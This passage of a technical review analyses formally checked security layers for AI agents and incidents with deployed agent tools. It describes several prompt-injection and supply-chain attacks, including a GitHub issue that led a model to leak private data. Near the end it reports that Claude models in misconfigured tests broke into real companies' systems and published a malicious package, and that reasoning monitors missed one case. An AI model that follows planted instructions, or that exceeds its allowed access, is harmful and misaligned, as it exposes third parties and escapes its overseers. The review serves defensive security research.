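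Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker, however capable, detects no violation of this kind if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The policy requires any two runs with the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. A single run always agrees with itself, so it can't break the policy alone. Any alarm about a single run would be false, so a checker that never raises false alarms can't raise any. They say the ingredients of the theorem are classical.

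They also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's actions one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked an action, and the ninth blocked one in three trials, about as often as some models blocked harmless actions. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and the other detected it in 17.

A checker can get around the theorem by comparing runs or by accepting false alarms. A designer can also prevent the problem by giving the part of the agent that proposes slots only the free hours, so the reason can't influence its answer. Private fields in Rust similarly restrict what code outside a module can access.

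### Can returned data act as an instruction?

In Rust, the bytes a program reads from a file are data, and the program's own code determines how they are used. An attacker needs an error such as memory corruption to turn them into instructions. For an agent, text from a file can become an instruction in normal use, as with the README file that contained an instruction for a coding assistant to run a program.

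*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that an agent's plans must comply with the policy even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes them. In the calculus, the model writes each plan as a program, all data carry labels showing where they came from, and the functions that perform sensitive actions check those labels first. The proof assumes that developers label the sources correctly, keep the checks in place and supply all the data within the program, so the calculus doesn't yet cover general exchanges with outside tools.

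The theorem also requires that the plan contain no `endorse`, an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. Useful work often requires something like it. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the account number has to come from the email, and a strict policy would reject it as untrusted. In both of the successful attacks in the paper, the plan endorsed untrusted data.

Much like Rust's keyword `unsafe`, `endorse` relies on someone's judgement to let a program past a check. In Rust, that judgement comes from a programmer whose work others can review before the program runs. In the calculus, the model writes the plan, including any use of `endorse`, before it reads the untrusted data, which helps. The surrounding software can also restrict or forbid `endorse`, much as `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` forbids `unsafe` in a crate. Forbidding `endorse` restores the guarantee, but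 the agent can then no longer pay the bill.

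## Experiments with small trusted cores for agents

The theorems about agents assume a correctly built checking layer. Several research groups have built checking layers, and some have measured how many attacks they stop and how much work the agent still gets done. In these designs, the language model and the data it reads are untrusted, and a smaller program decides which of the model's proposed actions may run. The designs differ in what that program checks and in how much else has to be correct for the checks to work.

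### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest sales report to the address in Bob's last email. In an ordinary agent, an instruction hidden in the email could change what the model does next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models to prevent this. One model sees the user's request but not the email, and writes the task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. In outline:

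```python
email = get_last_email("Bob")
address = extract_address(email)
report = get_file("sales report")
send_email(address, report)
```

The other model carries out the second line by reading the email and returning an address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the file isn't forwarded, because the program has no such step and the email can't add one. But the email can still supply an attacker's address, so the interpreter records where each value came from and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. A policy might allow the report to be sent only to people who already have access to it.

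CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, and that a value reaches a tool only if the policy accepts the value's sources. The second guarantee is only as good as the policy, while the first doesn't depend on one. The design doesn't fit requests such as "do whatever Bob asks in his email", where the steps have to come from untrusted text.

CaMeL's interpreter has to follow every value through the whole program. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that CaMeL's programs therefore can't define their own functions or use recursion. They also note that in longer conversations, the record of a value's source is lost once the value enters the model's context as ordinary text, for instance in a summary.

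### FIDES and the problem of who writes the labels

According to *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), Microsoft's FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it, and has proofs of two properties. Integrity noninterference means that changing untrusted data can't change decisions that are supposed to depend only on trusted data. Explicit secrecy means that secret data can't flow directly to anyone the labels exclude. It is weaker than full secrecy because an observer may still learn something about the secret data from which action a program chose.

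Both properties depend on someone supplying correct labels. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give an example that involves no attacker. A user adds a medical appointment to a calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleagues concerned. A simple rule could have blocked the email if the calendar tool had labelled the appointment private and the mail tool had declared that it sends data outside.

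Under the Model Context Protocol, such declarations are optional hints. Doshi and colleagues want to make them mandatory: each tool would need labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably believe the labels on its own tools, but in an open market the attacker writes the label on a malicious tool. Doshi and colleagues suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels, and they hope that software will eventually check some labels against the tool's code. As with a safe signature on a Rust function, somebody has to establish that the label is true.

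Their evidence so far is a formal model. A program called Alloy checked every sequence of steps in the model up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. This tests the logic of the rules, assuming every label is right.

### Scala's type checker as the checking layer

CaMeL checks values while a program runs, whereas TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, checks the program beforehand. The model writes its actions as Scala code, which the compiler either accepts or rejects with an error. The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through capabilities, which are ordinary program values, such as an open file, that carry permission to do something. With an experimental feature called capture checking, the compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use.

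Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. In the following sketch, `out` is an open file that the program may write to:

```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(k => k.length)
key.map(k => { out.write(k); k })
```

The method `map` applies a function to the wrapped value and wraps the result again. The second line computes the length of the key, and the compiler accepts it. The third line tries to write the key to the file. The compiler rejects it because `map` accepts only functions that use no capabilities, and this one uses `out`.

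If the model prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the content, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. When a task requires reading the secret, such as summarising a confidential contract, the program can pass it to a separate model that the user trusts. That model has no tools, and its answer comes back wrapped in `Classified`. An instruction hidden in the contract could spoil the summary but couldn't send it anywhere.

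The guarantee is that the submitted code can't move classified content to an unauthorised place, regardless of the model's goals or the text in its input. It doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, or what an external command does once the code starts it, because the Scala compiler can't check that command. TACIT restricts commands to a list, and Odersky and colleagues advise adding a sandbox where security is critical.

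The reusable part of TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines long, but the trusted core is much larger because it includes the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code and any trusted model. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underneath capture checking, but not yet for the claim that safe mode, the restricted language TACIT uses, delivers the promised properties.

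The compiler matters more in TACIT than it usually does in Rust, because TACIT's programmer is an untrusted model that may be following an attacker's instructions. The model could exploit a compiler bug like the one behind cve-rs to escape TACIT's restrictions.

### Libraries that Scala cannot check

Ordinary Scala code can cast a value to another type without a check, or inspect and call objects through reflection. Either could stop the compiler from tracking a capability, so safe mode forbids both. But most existing libraries weren't written in safe mode, and an agent that couldn't use any of them wouldn't be very useful.

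Odersky and colleagues handle this much as Rust does. Safe code may use a global object or function only if its implementation is also safe or someone has marked it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler skips the safe-mode restrictions for marked code, and the programmer who adds the mark takes responsibility for it. Their example is a cache that stores a function's earlier results in a mutable table. The compiler would normally reject the table because changing it is an effect. The cache is harmless if the table holds only results of earlier calls and the function always gives the same answer for the same input. A person or a formal proof has to establish both conditions.

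The compiler defines which parts of Scala's standard library to assume safe. These include most of Scala's main package but not the global print functions, which could leak a secret into the model's context. An interface can also hide individual members of an assumed-safe library from the agent's code.

The rules for global code don't apply to objects that the program receives as capabilities. These objects can come from any module, including unchecked ones. If the application gives the agent a mail client, the type checker tracks which code can use the client but doesn't check the client's own code. Whoever designs the interface decides which of the client's functions the agent can reach.

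Odersky and colleagues note that RustBelt showed how to justify such a boundary between checked and unchecked code. Nobody has done the same for TACIT's libraries. Until someone does, one wrong `@assumeSafe` mark could void the guarantee for every program that can call the marked code, as one unsound wrapper does in Rust.

### Testing TACIT with secrets

To test the guarantee, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of passwords, keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the `Classified` wrapper and once without it. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

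Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials, both of which used a pretence, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 11 trials, including 8 of the 11 with malicious requests. The better-trained model therefore resisted every injection even without the wrapper, which prevented leaks mainly when the user was the attacker.

The wrapper didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. Claude completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers suspect that Claude's lower figure without the wrapper is partly an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

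Agents also performed about as well writing Scala as they did calling tools directly. On a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines and shops, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. MiniMax resolved 41.7% of 300 real software issues with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer service tests, at most about 8% of the code snippets needed a second attempt after a compiler error.

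### CaMeL and TACIT on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, plants attacks in the data the agent reads, and counts both the tasks completed and the attacks that achieve their goal. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it with the same two models that an earlier CaMeL evaluation had used, and set the published CaMeL figures beside their own. The shares of tasks completed were as follows:

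| Setting | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system faced 963 attacks per model, or 1,926 in all, and each let one through by AgentDojo's count. TACIT's failure is debatable. The user asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the policy allows for public reviews. AgentDojo checks the output for certain text, so it counted the attack as successful because hotel B's name appeared.

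Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates of TACIT and CaMeL comparable, which is true for banking tasks but not for every model and task type. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 28.5 percentage points fewer workspace tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks than CaMeL, while CaMeL with Gemini almost always failed at travel tasks. The completion rate evidently depends a good deal on how well a model writes the style of program each system requires. The comparison includes no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many more tasks an agent fails when either guarantee is enforced.

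Both models date from 2025. The type checker works the same way with a newer model, but the completion rates would probably change. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, and nobody had adapted them to defeat either system.

### Sending one report to one address

Agenra controls both what an agent may do and how often. Its central checks are functions written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of the same functions that run.

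In their main example, an agent must remove the private fields from a confidential report and send the rest to Alice, once. A document that the agent reads along the way may tell it to send the full report, use a different address or send the message again. The agent should make five calls:

1. `Read` fetches the report, which Agenra labels Confidential.
2. `Sanitize`, a function supplied by the application, copies the approved fields into a new value, which Agenra labels Public. The original stays Confidential.
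3. `Lookup` fetches Alice's record from the company directory, and the Lean core stores the address in it as the only permitted destination.
4. `Extract` takes the address out of the record.
5. `Send` mails the sanitized copy to that address.

The agent refers to stored values by name instead of passing their contents, so it can't submit the full report and call it the sanitized copy. When the agent proposes the fifth call, the Lean core checks that everything in the message is Public, that the body came from `Sanitize` and that the recipient matches the stored address. It also checks that a send remains on each of two permission lists, one for the user and one for the application. The mail tool runs only after all these checks pass and the core deducts the send from both lists.

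A request to send the full report fails because the report is Confidential, and a request with a different address fails because the addresses don't match. A repeated request fails because no sends remain, even if the mail server rejected the first message, since Agenra can't always tell whether a failed call had some effect.

An application can also require a person to approve the exact message, and each approval works once. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that, with this option, every send Agenra allows has a Public body produced by `Sanitize`, goes to the address the directory supplied and uses up a matching approval. Each task allows at most one send. The result holds whatever the agent proposes, assuming that several parts outside the proof work correctly.

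### What the Lean proof still trusts

The Python code around the Lean core translates the policy into the form that Lean reads, matches the agent's names to stored values and passes messages back and forth. After Lean approves a call, Python has to make exactly that call with the same arguments. The theorems about the Lean core don't cover this step, so they would all still be true if Python sent the message to another address. Agenra also doesn't isolate other Python code running in the same process, so the developers have to keep untrusted code out of that process.

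The proof also assumes the sanitizer is correct. The Public label comes from the policy's statement that `Sanitize` produces public text. If the function accidentally leaves in a column of salaries, the output is still labelled Public and Lean allows the send.

Each tool comes with a declaration of its effects, and the Lean core uses it to decide which permissions the tool needs. To test a wrong declaration, the researchers registered a tool that deletes several items at once but declared fewer effects than it had. The monitor allowed a deletion that nobody had permitted. A Rust proof has the same weakness where it relies on a stated condition for a C function. The directory, the people who approve messages and Lean's compiler also have to be right.

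Even when all these parts work, the policy can omit a necessary rule. The researchers' original policy didn't require the body to come from `Sanitize`, so the agent could have sent Alice any public text. The rule added to require this checks only the last step, so an agent could still pass an attacker's document through `Sanitize` and send Alice the result. Requiring the input to `Sanitize` to come from `Read` closes that gap and still permits all six legitimate orders of the calls. Lean can't discover such a rule by itself, because it has no information about what the user wanted.

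### Changing the permissions later

Developers often revise an agent's permissions, and even loosening a rule can break something. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. For each call, Agenra uses the earliest matching permission that still has uses left. An agent that deletes A and then B uses both permissions and succeeds.

A developer now widens the earlier permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, Agenra uses up the widened permission because it comes first. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again, which the old rules prevented, but can no longer delete B.

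Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a check that certifies a revision if every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. They tested it on 51 revisions of their own, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions kept all the old workflows and 30 lost at least one. The check certified all 21 and none of the 30.

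The 21 certified revisions are not all harmless, because the check doesn't test for new dangers. In the report example, raising the number of allowed sends from one to two passes the check because the agent can still send once, but the agent may now also send a second message if someone approves it. Developers need a separate search for forbidden sequences, which slows quickly as the sequences get longer. For the report application, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching up to eight took about two and a half minutes.

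Only one revision came from a real agent application. Dyad, a tool for building software with AI, had raised its free allowance from five messages to ten, and the check certified the change. Unlike the real Dyad, Agenra's model doesn't give a message back when it fails or renew the allowance after a while.

### How much the agent trials show

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also ran live agents on the report task with no guard, with a simple guard handwritten for the task, and with Agenra. In 20 runs with fixed attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the confidential report 15 times, and a Hermes model sent it once. With either guard, neither model sent it.

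The guards didn't help the agents finish the task. Under attack, Qwen completed it in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. Without an attack, both models completed it in all five runs. A checking layer can stop an agent from doing what the attacker wants, but it can't make a confused agent return to the task.

These trials don't show an advantage for the proved core over the hand-written guard. They used the original policy, without the rule about where the body comes from. In a replay of the recorded calls, that policy allowed five messages that the hand-written guard would have stopped. The proof was correct, but the policy lacked a condition that the guard checked in a few lines of code. With the added rule, Agenra stops those messages too.

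In trials on GitHub tasks with recent Claude models, none of the attacks succeeded even without a guard, so the researchers conclude that those trials show no security benefit. Fixed attacks become a less useful test of a guard as models learn to resist them, and the case for a guarantee depends increasingly on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

In a later test in the same study, the researchers rewrote the report task on top of CaMeL's policy engine, without CaMeL's planner or interpreter. Both the Agenra and CaMeL versions gave the required answer on all 384 schedules of calls, approvals and retries, and in all 32 cases with a working database. CaMeL had no built-in way to count sends or remember approvals, so the researchers added this in Python. The CaMeL version had 13 branches and nine changeable fields, while the Agenra version had three branches and one changeable field but needed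 37 extra lines of declarations. CaMeL's engine can therefore enforce these rules too, but more of them are in hand-written code that Agenra's revision check can't analyse.

### Language models inside the trusted core

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls an operating system for agents, which does far more than Agenra. The system verifies agents' identities, filters what they read, labels what they remember and limits what their tools can do. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use, then enforces that list with eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs inside the Linux kernel. The same limits apply to any programs the tool starts. So a malicious tool can't reach a file outside its list, provided that Linux enforces the rules correctly.

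Fixed rules decide in most cases what goes on the list that eBPF enforces. A language model decides the ambiguous cases, based on whether an action fits the user's goal, and another screens incoming text for injections. Both models can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause them. If the first model approves too much, eBPF will enforce a list that is too permissive, although the agent's overall permissions still limit the damage.

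In their discussion of limitations, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these classifiers belong to the trusted core, because their decisions affect what reaches the agent and what it may do. However, the formal list of trusted parts in the security analysis omits the classifiers, which are the least predictable parts of the core. Zou and colleagues propose investigating whether the fixed rules could work without the judging model.

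When several skills form a workflow, AgentKernel gives the workflow only the permissions that all of them share, which is meant to ensure that combining skills never adds permissions. Taken literally, this rule would stop a skill that only reads files and a skill that only sends mail from leaking data together, because they have no permissions in common. But it would also leave the workflow unable to read or send anything. Zou and colleagues had not yet measured AgentKernel's speed under realistic workloads or its resistance to attacks, so the case for its security still rests on arguments about its architecture.

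### PunkGo: memory-safe records of what agents report

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a kernel written in Rust that keeps a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions on its owner's computer. PunkGo computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each record and combines these into a single hash for the whole log. If someone changes an old record, the combined hash no longer matches. In one test, Zhang changed the third of five records directly in the database, and verification failed, as it should. Other tests confirmed that agents couldn't act on targets outside their permissions or exceed their budgets. Recording an action takes about 1.3 milliseconds.

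PunkGo's main pipeline contains no unsafe blocks, and Zhang says Rust's memory safety rules out errors such as reading freed memory. But the reference version stores its log in SQLite, a database library written in C, so some crate beneath the pipeline must contain unsafe code. SQLite normally runs inside the process that uses it, so a memory error there could corrupt the kernel's data. Like axum, PunkGo therefore depends on the unsafe code beneath it, though a barrier like Omniglot's could reduce that dependence.

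PunkGo's reliance on agents' own reports is probably a more serious limit than memory errors. The agent, not the kernel, runs each command and then tells PunkGo what it did. PunkGo checks the form of the report but not whether it is true. An agent that deletes a file and reports nothing leaves no record. Zhang acknowledges this limit and compares PunkGo to a public log of website certificates, which records what an authority claims to have issued. Still, the limit is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of a complete record of every action. The completeness property covers only actions that an agent submits, has permission for and has enough budget for.

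PunkGo doesn't record rejected requests either. Zhang argues that this is acceptable because each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, so an agent can't keep probing for weaknesses. But in the pipeline the paper describes, a forbidden request fails at the first step, before the kernel reserves any budget, so an agent could apparently probe without using any budget or leaving a record.

### The trusted parts side by side

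*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026, a different author of the same name) gives an unusually full list of trusted parts. It describes a runtime for agents that add tools and skills to themselves. An agent may expand the set of actions it can request, but this doesn't give it permission to perform them. In tests, the full runtime completed all 33 tasks, and none of 119 checks found an unauthorised effect. The paper reports a known exception to the rule that every action must pass all the runtime's checks.

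The trusted parts of Agent libOS include the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and any person who approves a request. If the user turns on the graphical interface, it and all the libraries it depends on must be trusted too. An MCP tool on the same computer runs as an ordinary program with the host account's permissions, so Agent libOS has to trust it to keep to its declared role.

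All these systems have more trusted parts than the phrase "small core" suggests. The table lists the main property each system offers and what must be correct for that property to hold. If a system enforces a policy, the policy must also be suitable.

| System | Main property | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text adds no steps to the plan, and values reach tools only as the policy allows | The interpreter, the records of where values came from, and the tools |
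| FIDES | Untrusted data doesn't change protected decisions, and secrets don't flow directly to excluded readers | The labels, and the program that carries and checks them |
| TACIT | Code written by the model can't move classified data to an unauthorised place | The Scala compiler and runtime, TACIT's library, every library assumed safe, permitted external commands, and the trusted model if there is one |
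| Agenra | In the report example, at most one send, with a sanitized body and the directory's address | The Python layer, Lean's compiler and runtime, the sanitizer, the directory, the tools' declared effects, and the people who approve messages |
| AgentKernel | Tools stay within the limits computed for them | The identity registry, the local kernel, its connections to models, tools and storage, Linux's eBPF, the cryptography, and two language-model classifiers |
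| Agent libOS | New tools and skills bring no new permissions over existing resources | The runtime, the Python interpreter, tool providers, the database, the operating system, and the people who approve requests |
| PunkGo | Agents can't alter the record of a past action unnoticed | The kernel, SQLite and the crates that connect to it, the hardware, the hash function, and anyone with full control of the computer |

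## Failures in deployed agent tools

Researchers tested CaMeL, Agenra and similar systems on prepared tasks, with tools they knew. In deployment, anyone can publish a tool for agents and change it later. Surveys of public tools and reports of failures show which of a checking layer's assumptions don't hold in practice.

### Flaws in public tool servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner searched for 31 text patterns that suggest a problem and flagged at least one serious problem in 11.1% of the scanned servers.

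Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct. Multiplying the share of servers flagged for a problem by the share of correct findings gives a better estimate:

| Problem | Servers flagged | Findings judged correct | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server is open to the network without access control | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
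| Server passes a caller's login token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Text in a request can run as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Server takes broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |

Kraishan classes the first three as serious. Together they affect about 7.6% of the scanned servers, mostly through missing access control, an ordinary fault that has little to do with language models.

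The scanner found no case of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an earlier study found it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The two studies used different detectors and examined different servers, and Kraishan's patterns can't detect disguised instructions. This result is therefore good evidence only that undisguised poisoning is rare in the official registry.

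Reading code doesn't reveal how a running server is configured, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Some let an outsider alter the server's database queries. Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control access to web services. Those servers aren't necessarily insecure, because a server that offers only public information may not need a login.

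Some servers can't be audited from their code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers then active in the registry (16.0%) offered a network address but neither a package nor a link to source code. A Rust reviewer doesn't have this problem with crates.io, which distributes the source.

Even a thorough review may soon be out of date. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool starts doing something else.

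Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code, so popularity is a poor substitute for review. Many projects may also have nobody to fix them. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned.

### Skills and their hidden dependencies

A skill usually consists of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts to run. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces with a code scanner and a language-model classifier, and flagged 26.1% as flawed. When they tested the method on skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the flawed skills.

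The 26.1% covers problems ranging from code that steals passwords to a dependency without a fixed version number. Only 5.2% of the skills contained patterns that strongly suggested malice. The researchers also had to leave out 7,353 skills that had disappeared before the analysis, and a marketplace is more likely to remove malicious skills than harmless ones.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills were malicious, or 0.16%. But Cisco counted more than 800 in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most came from a few large campaigns. The estimated share therefore depends heavily on which registry the researchers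 examined and whether a campaign had reached it.

Skills also have dependencies, which *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced for 1.43 million skills. Of these, 36.6% depended directly on something else: 8.9% on another skill, 15.5% on a software package and 22.2% on an outside service, with some overlap. Only 1.4% had a field where an author could declare such dependencies. The researchers had to recover the rest from the instructions and scripts.

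One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 lists three other skills and no packages, but it brings in 1,754 packages through those three skills. Across the whole collection, skills inherited about 72% of their links to npm (JavaScript) packages and 73% of their links to PyPI (Python) packages from other skills. Someone who reads only the skill they are installing would see none of these inherited packages, much as axum's own source contains none of the unsafe code in its dependencies.

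A Rust team can use cargo-vet to check every crate against a list. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that MCP, by contrast, has no standard configuration file that a scanner could read to find an application's servers, and that no vulnerability database covers those servers.

### The GitHub leak

Tools without any of these flaws can still do harm together, like the file reader and the mail tool. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, using demonstration repositories (collections of project files). The agent could read the user's public and private repositories and propose changes to them. Anyone can file an issue (a problem report) on a public repository.

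The researchers planted instructions for an agent in an issue they filed on a public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model followed the instructions, reading private repositories and putting what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anybody could see it. The leaked information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

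Every tool worked correctly, and the user's account had permission for every call, but the calls were harmful in combination. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call, but many users turn off these requests by choosing "Always Allow".

Routing every call through a reviewed core would have prevented the leak only if the core's policy applied to combinations of calls. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That stops this leak but also blocks a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another. The labels Doshi and colleagues propose would allow a narrower rule against moving private data to a public place.

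GitHub later added a narrower safeguard. Since August 2025, its server has by default blocked calls that would expose recognisable secrets, such as access keys, in public repositories. GitHub (2025) acknowledges that this doesn't stop leaks of other private data, so the safeguard wouldn't have protected the salary.

### A mail tool that turned malicious

In September 2025, someone published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, using the name of the email delivery company Postmark without the company's involvement. Postmark reports that the publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a copy of each email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

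A reviewer of version 1.0.15 would have found a working mail tool without the malicious code, but assuming that this review still applied after an update would have been a mistake.

A core that checked only the model's calls wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the model proposed an acceptable recipient and text, and the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. In Agenra, the tool's declaration of its effects would have been wrong. Limiting the tool's network access to Postmark's own service might not have helped either, because blind copies are a normal feature of email. Complete mediation has to include a check of the finished message, after the tool has done its work.

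Installing only the exact version that someone had reviewed would also have kept out the malicious version. This works for software that runs on the user's computer. But the operator of a remote server can replace the code behind an address without publishing anything, so the user can't choose to keep using the reviewed version.

The discovery didn't remove the tool from circulation entirely. Jia and colleagues found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp in 2026. Other skills in the same repository depended on that skill but didn't mention postmark-mcp by name.

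### Compromised libraries inside the agent

A checking layer normally treats tools as suspect and the software around the model as trusted. The attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common way to call different language models, showed that this trusted software can also be compromised. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM (2026).

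The malicious code stole passwords and access keys. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger it, even if no program used the library. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its researchers had received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency of an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor.

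Checking every tool call would not have stopped the theft, because the theft involved no tool call. The malicious code ran with the permissions of the program that installed it. If that program also contained the checking layer, the code could have read the layer's data or disabled the layer. A sandbox around the whole program could have limited the damage by blocking unknown network addresses.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their release process. According to their notice, which METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats, customers who used the official packaged version of LiteLLM's server were unaffected because it installs pinned versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the maintainers then released a clean version from a rebuilt process that uses isolated environments.

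Seven weeks later, another attack compromised Guardrails AI's library for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. It was part of a campaign on 11 May 2026 that produced 404 malicious package versions, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* explains that the attackers had hijacked valid publishing credentials. A check that the release came from its usual publisher could therefore succeed even though the code was malicious. Reviewing such a library protects its users only if they run the reviewed copy with the same dependencies.

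### Tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on a false assumption about their environment. The Claude models' task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, the models entered real organisations' systems.

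Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, which involved six of the runs. In one, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the intended target, found the real company online and gained access to its data in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to look for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

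In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been misinformed. In its September assessment, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models and added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw and reran it from points in the original record. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic described this as biased reasoning and recklessness.

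If a guarantee treats the model as untrusted, why the model acted as it did matters less than whether it could reach the outside world. Anthropic believes isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the incidents. A reviewed core that controlled every network connection would therefore have worked. But everyone involved thought such a barrier was already in place. They could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside connection from the test machine, but not by reviewing the written policy.

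A barrier can also be flawed. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test. Correct settings alone wouldn't have prevented the escape. OpenAI's models then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also covers the episode.

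Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A language model in the trusted core is evidently a weaker check if it accepts the untrusted model's account of the situation.

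### What incident reports leave out

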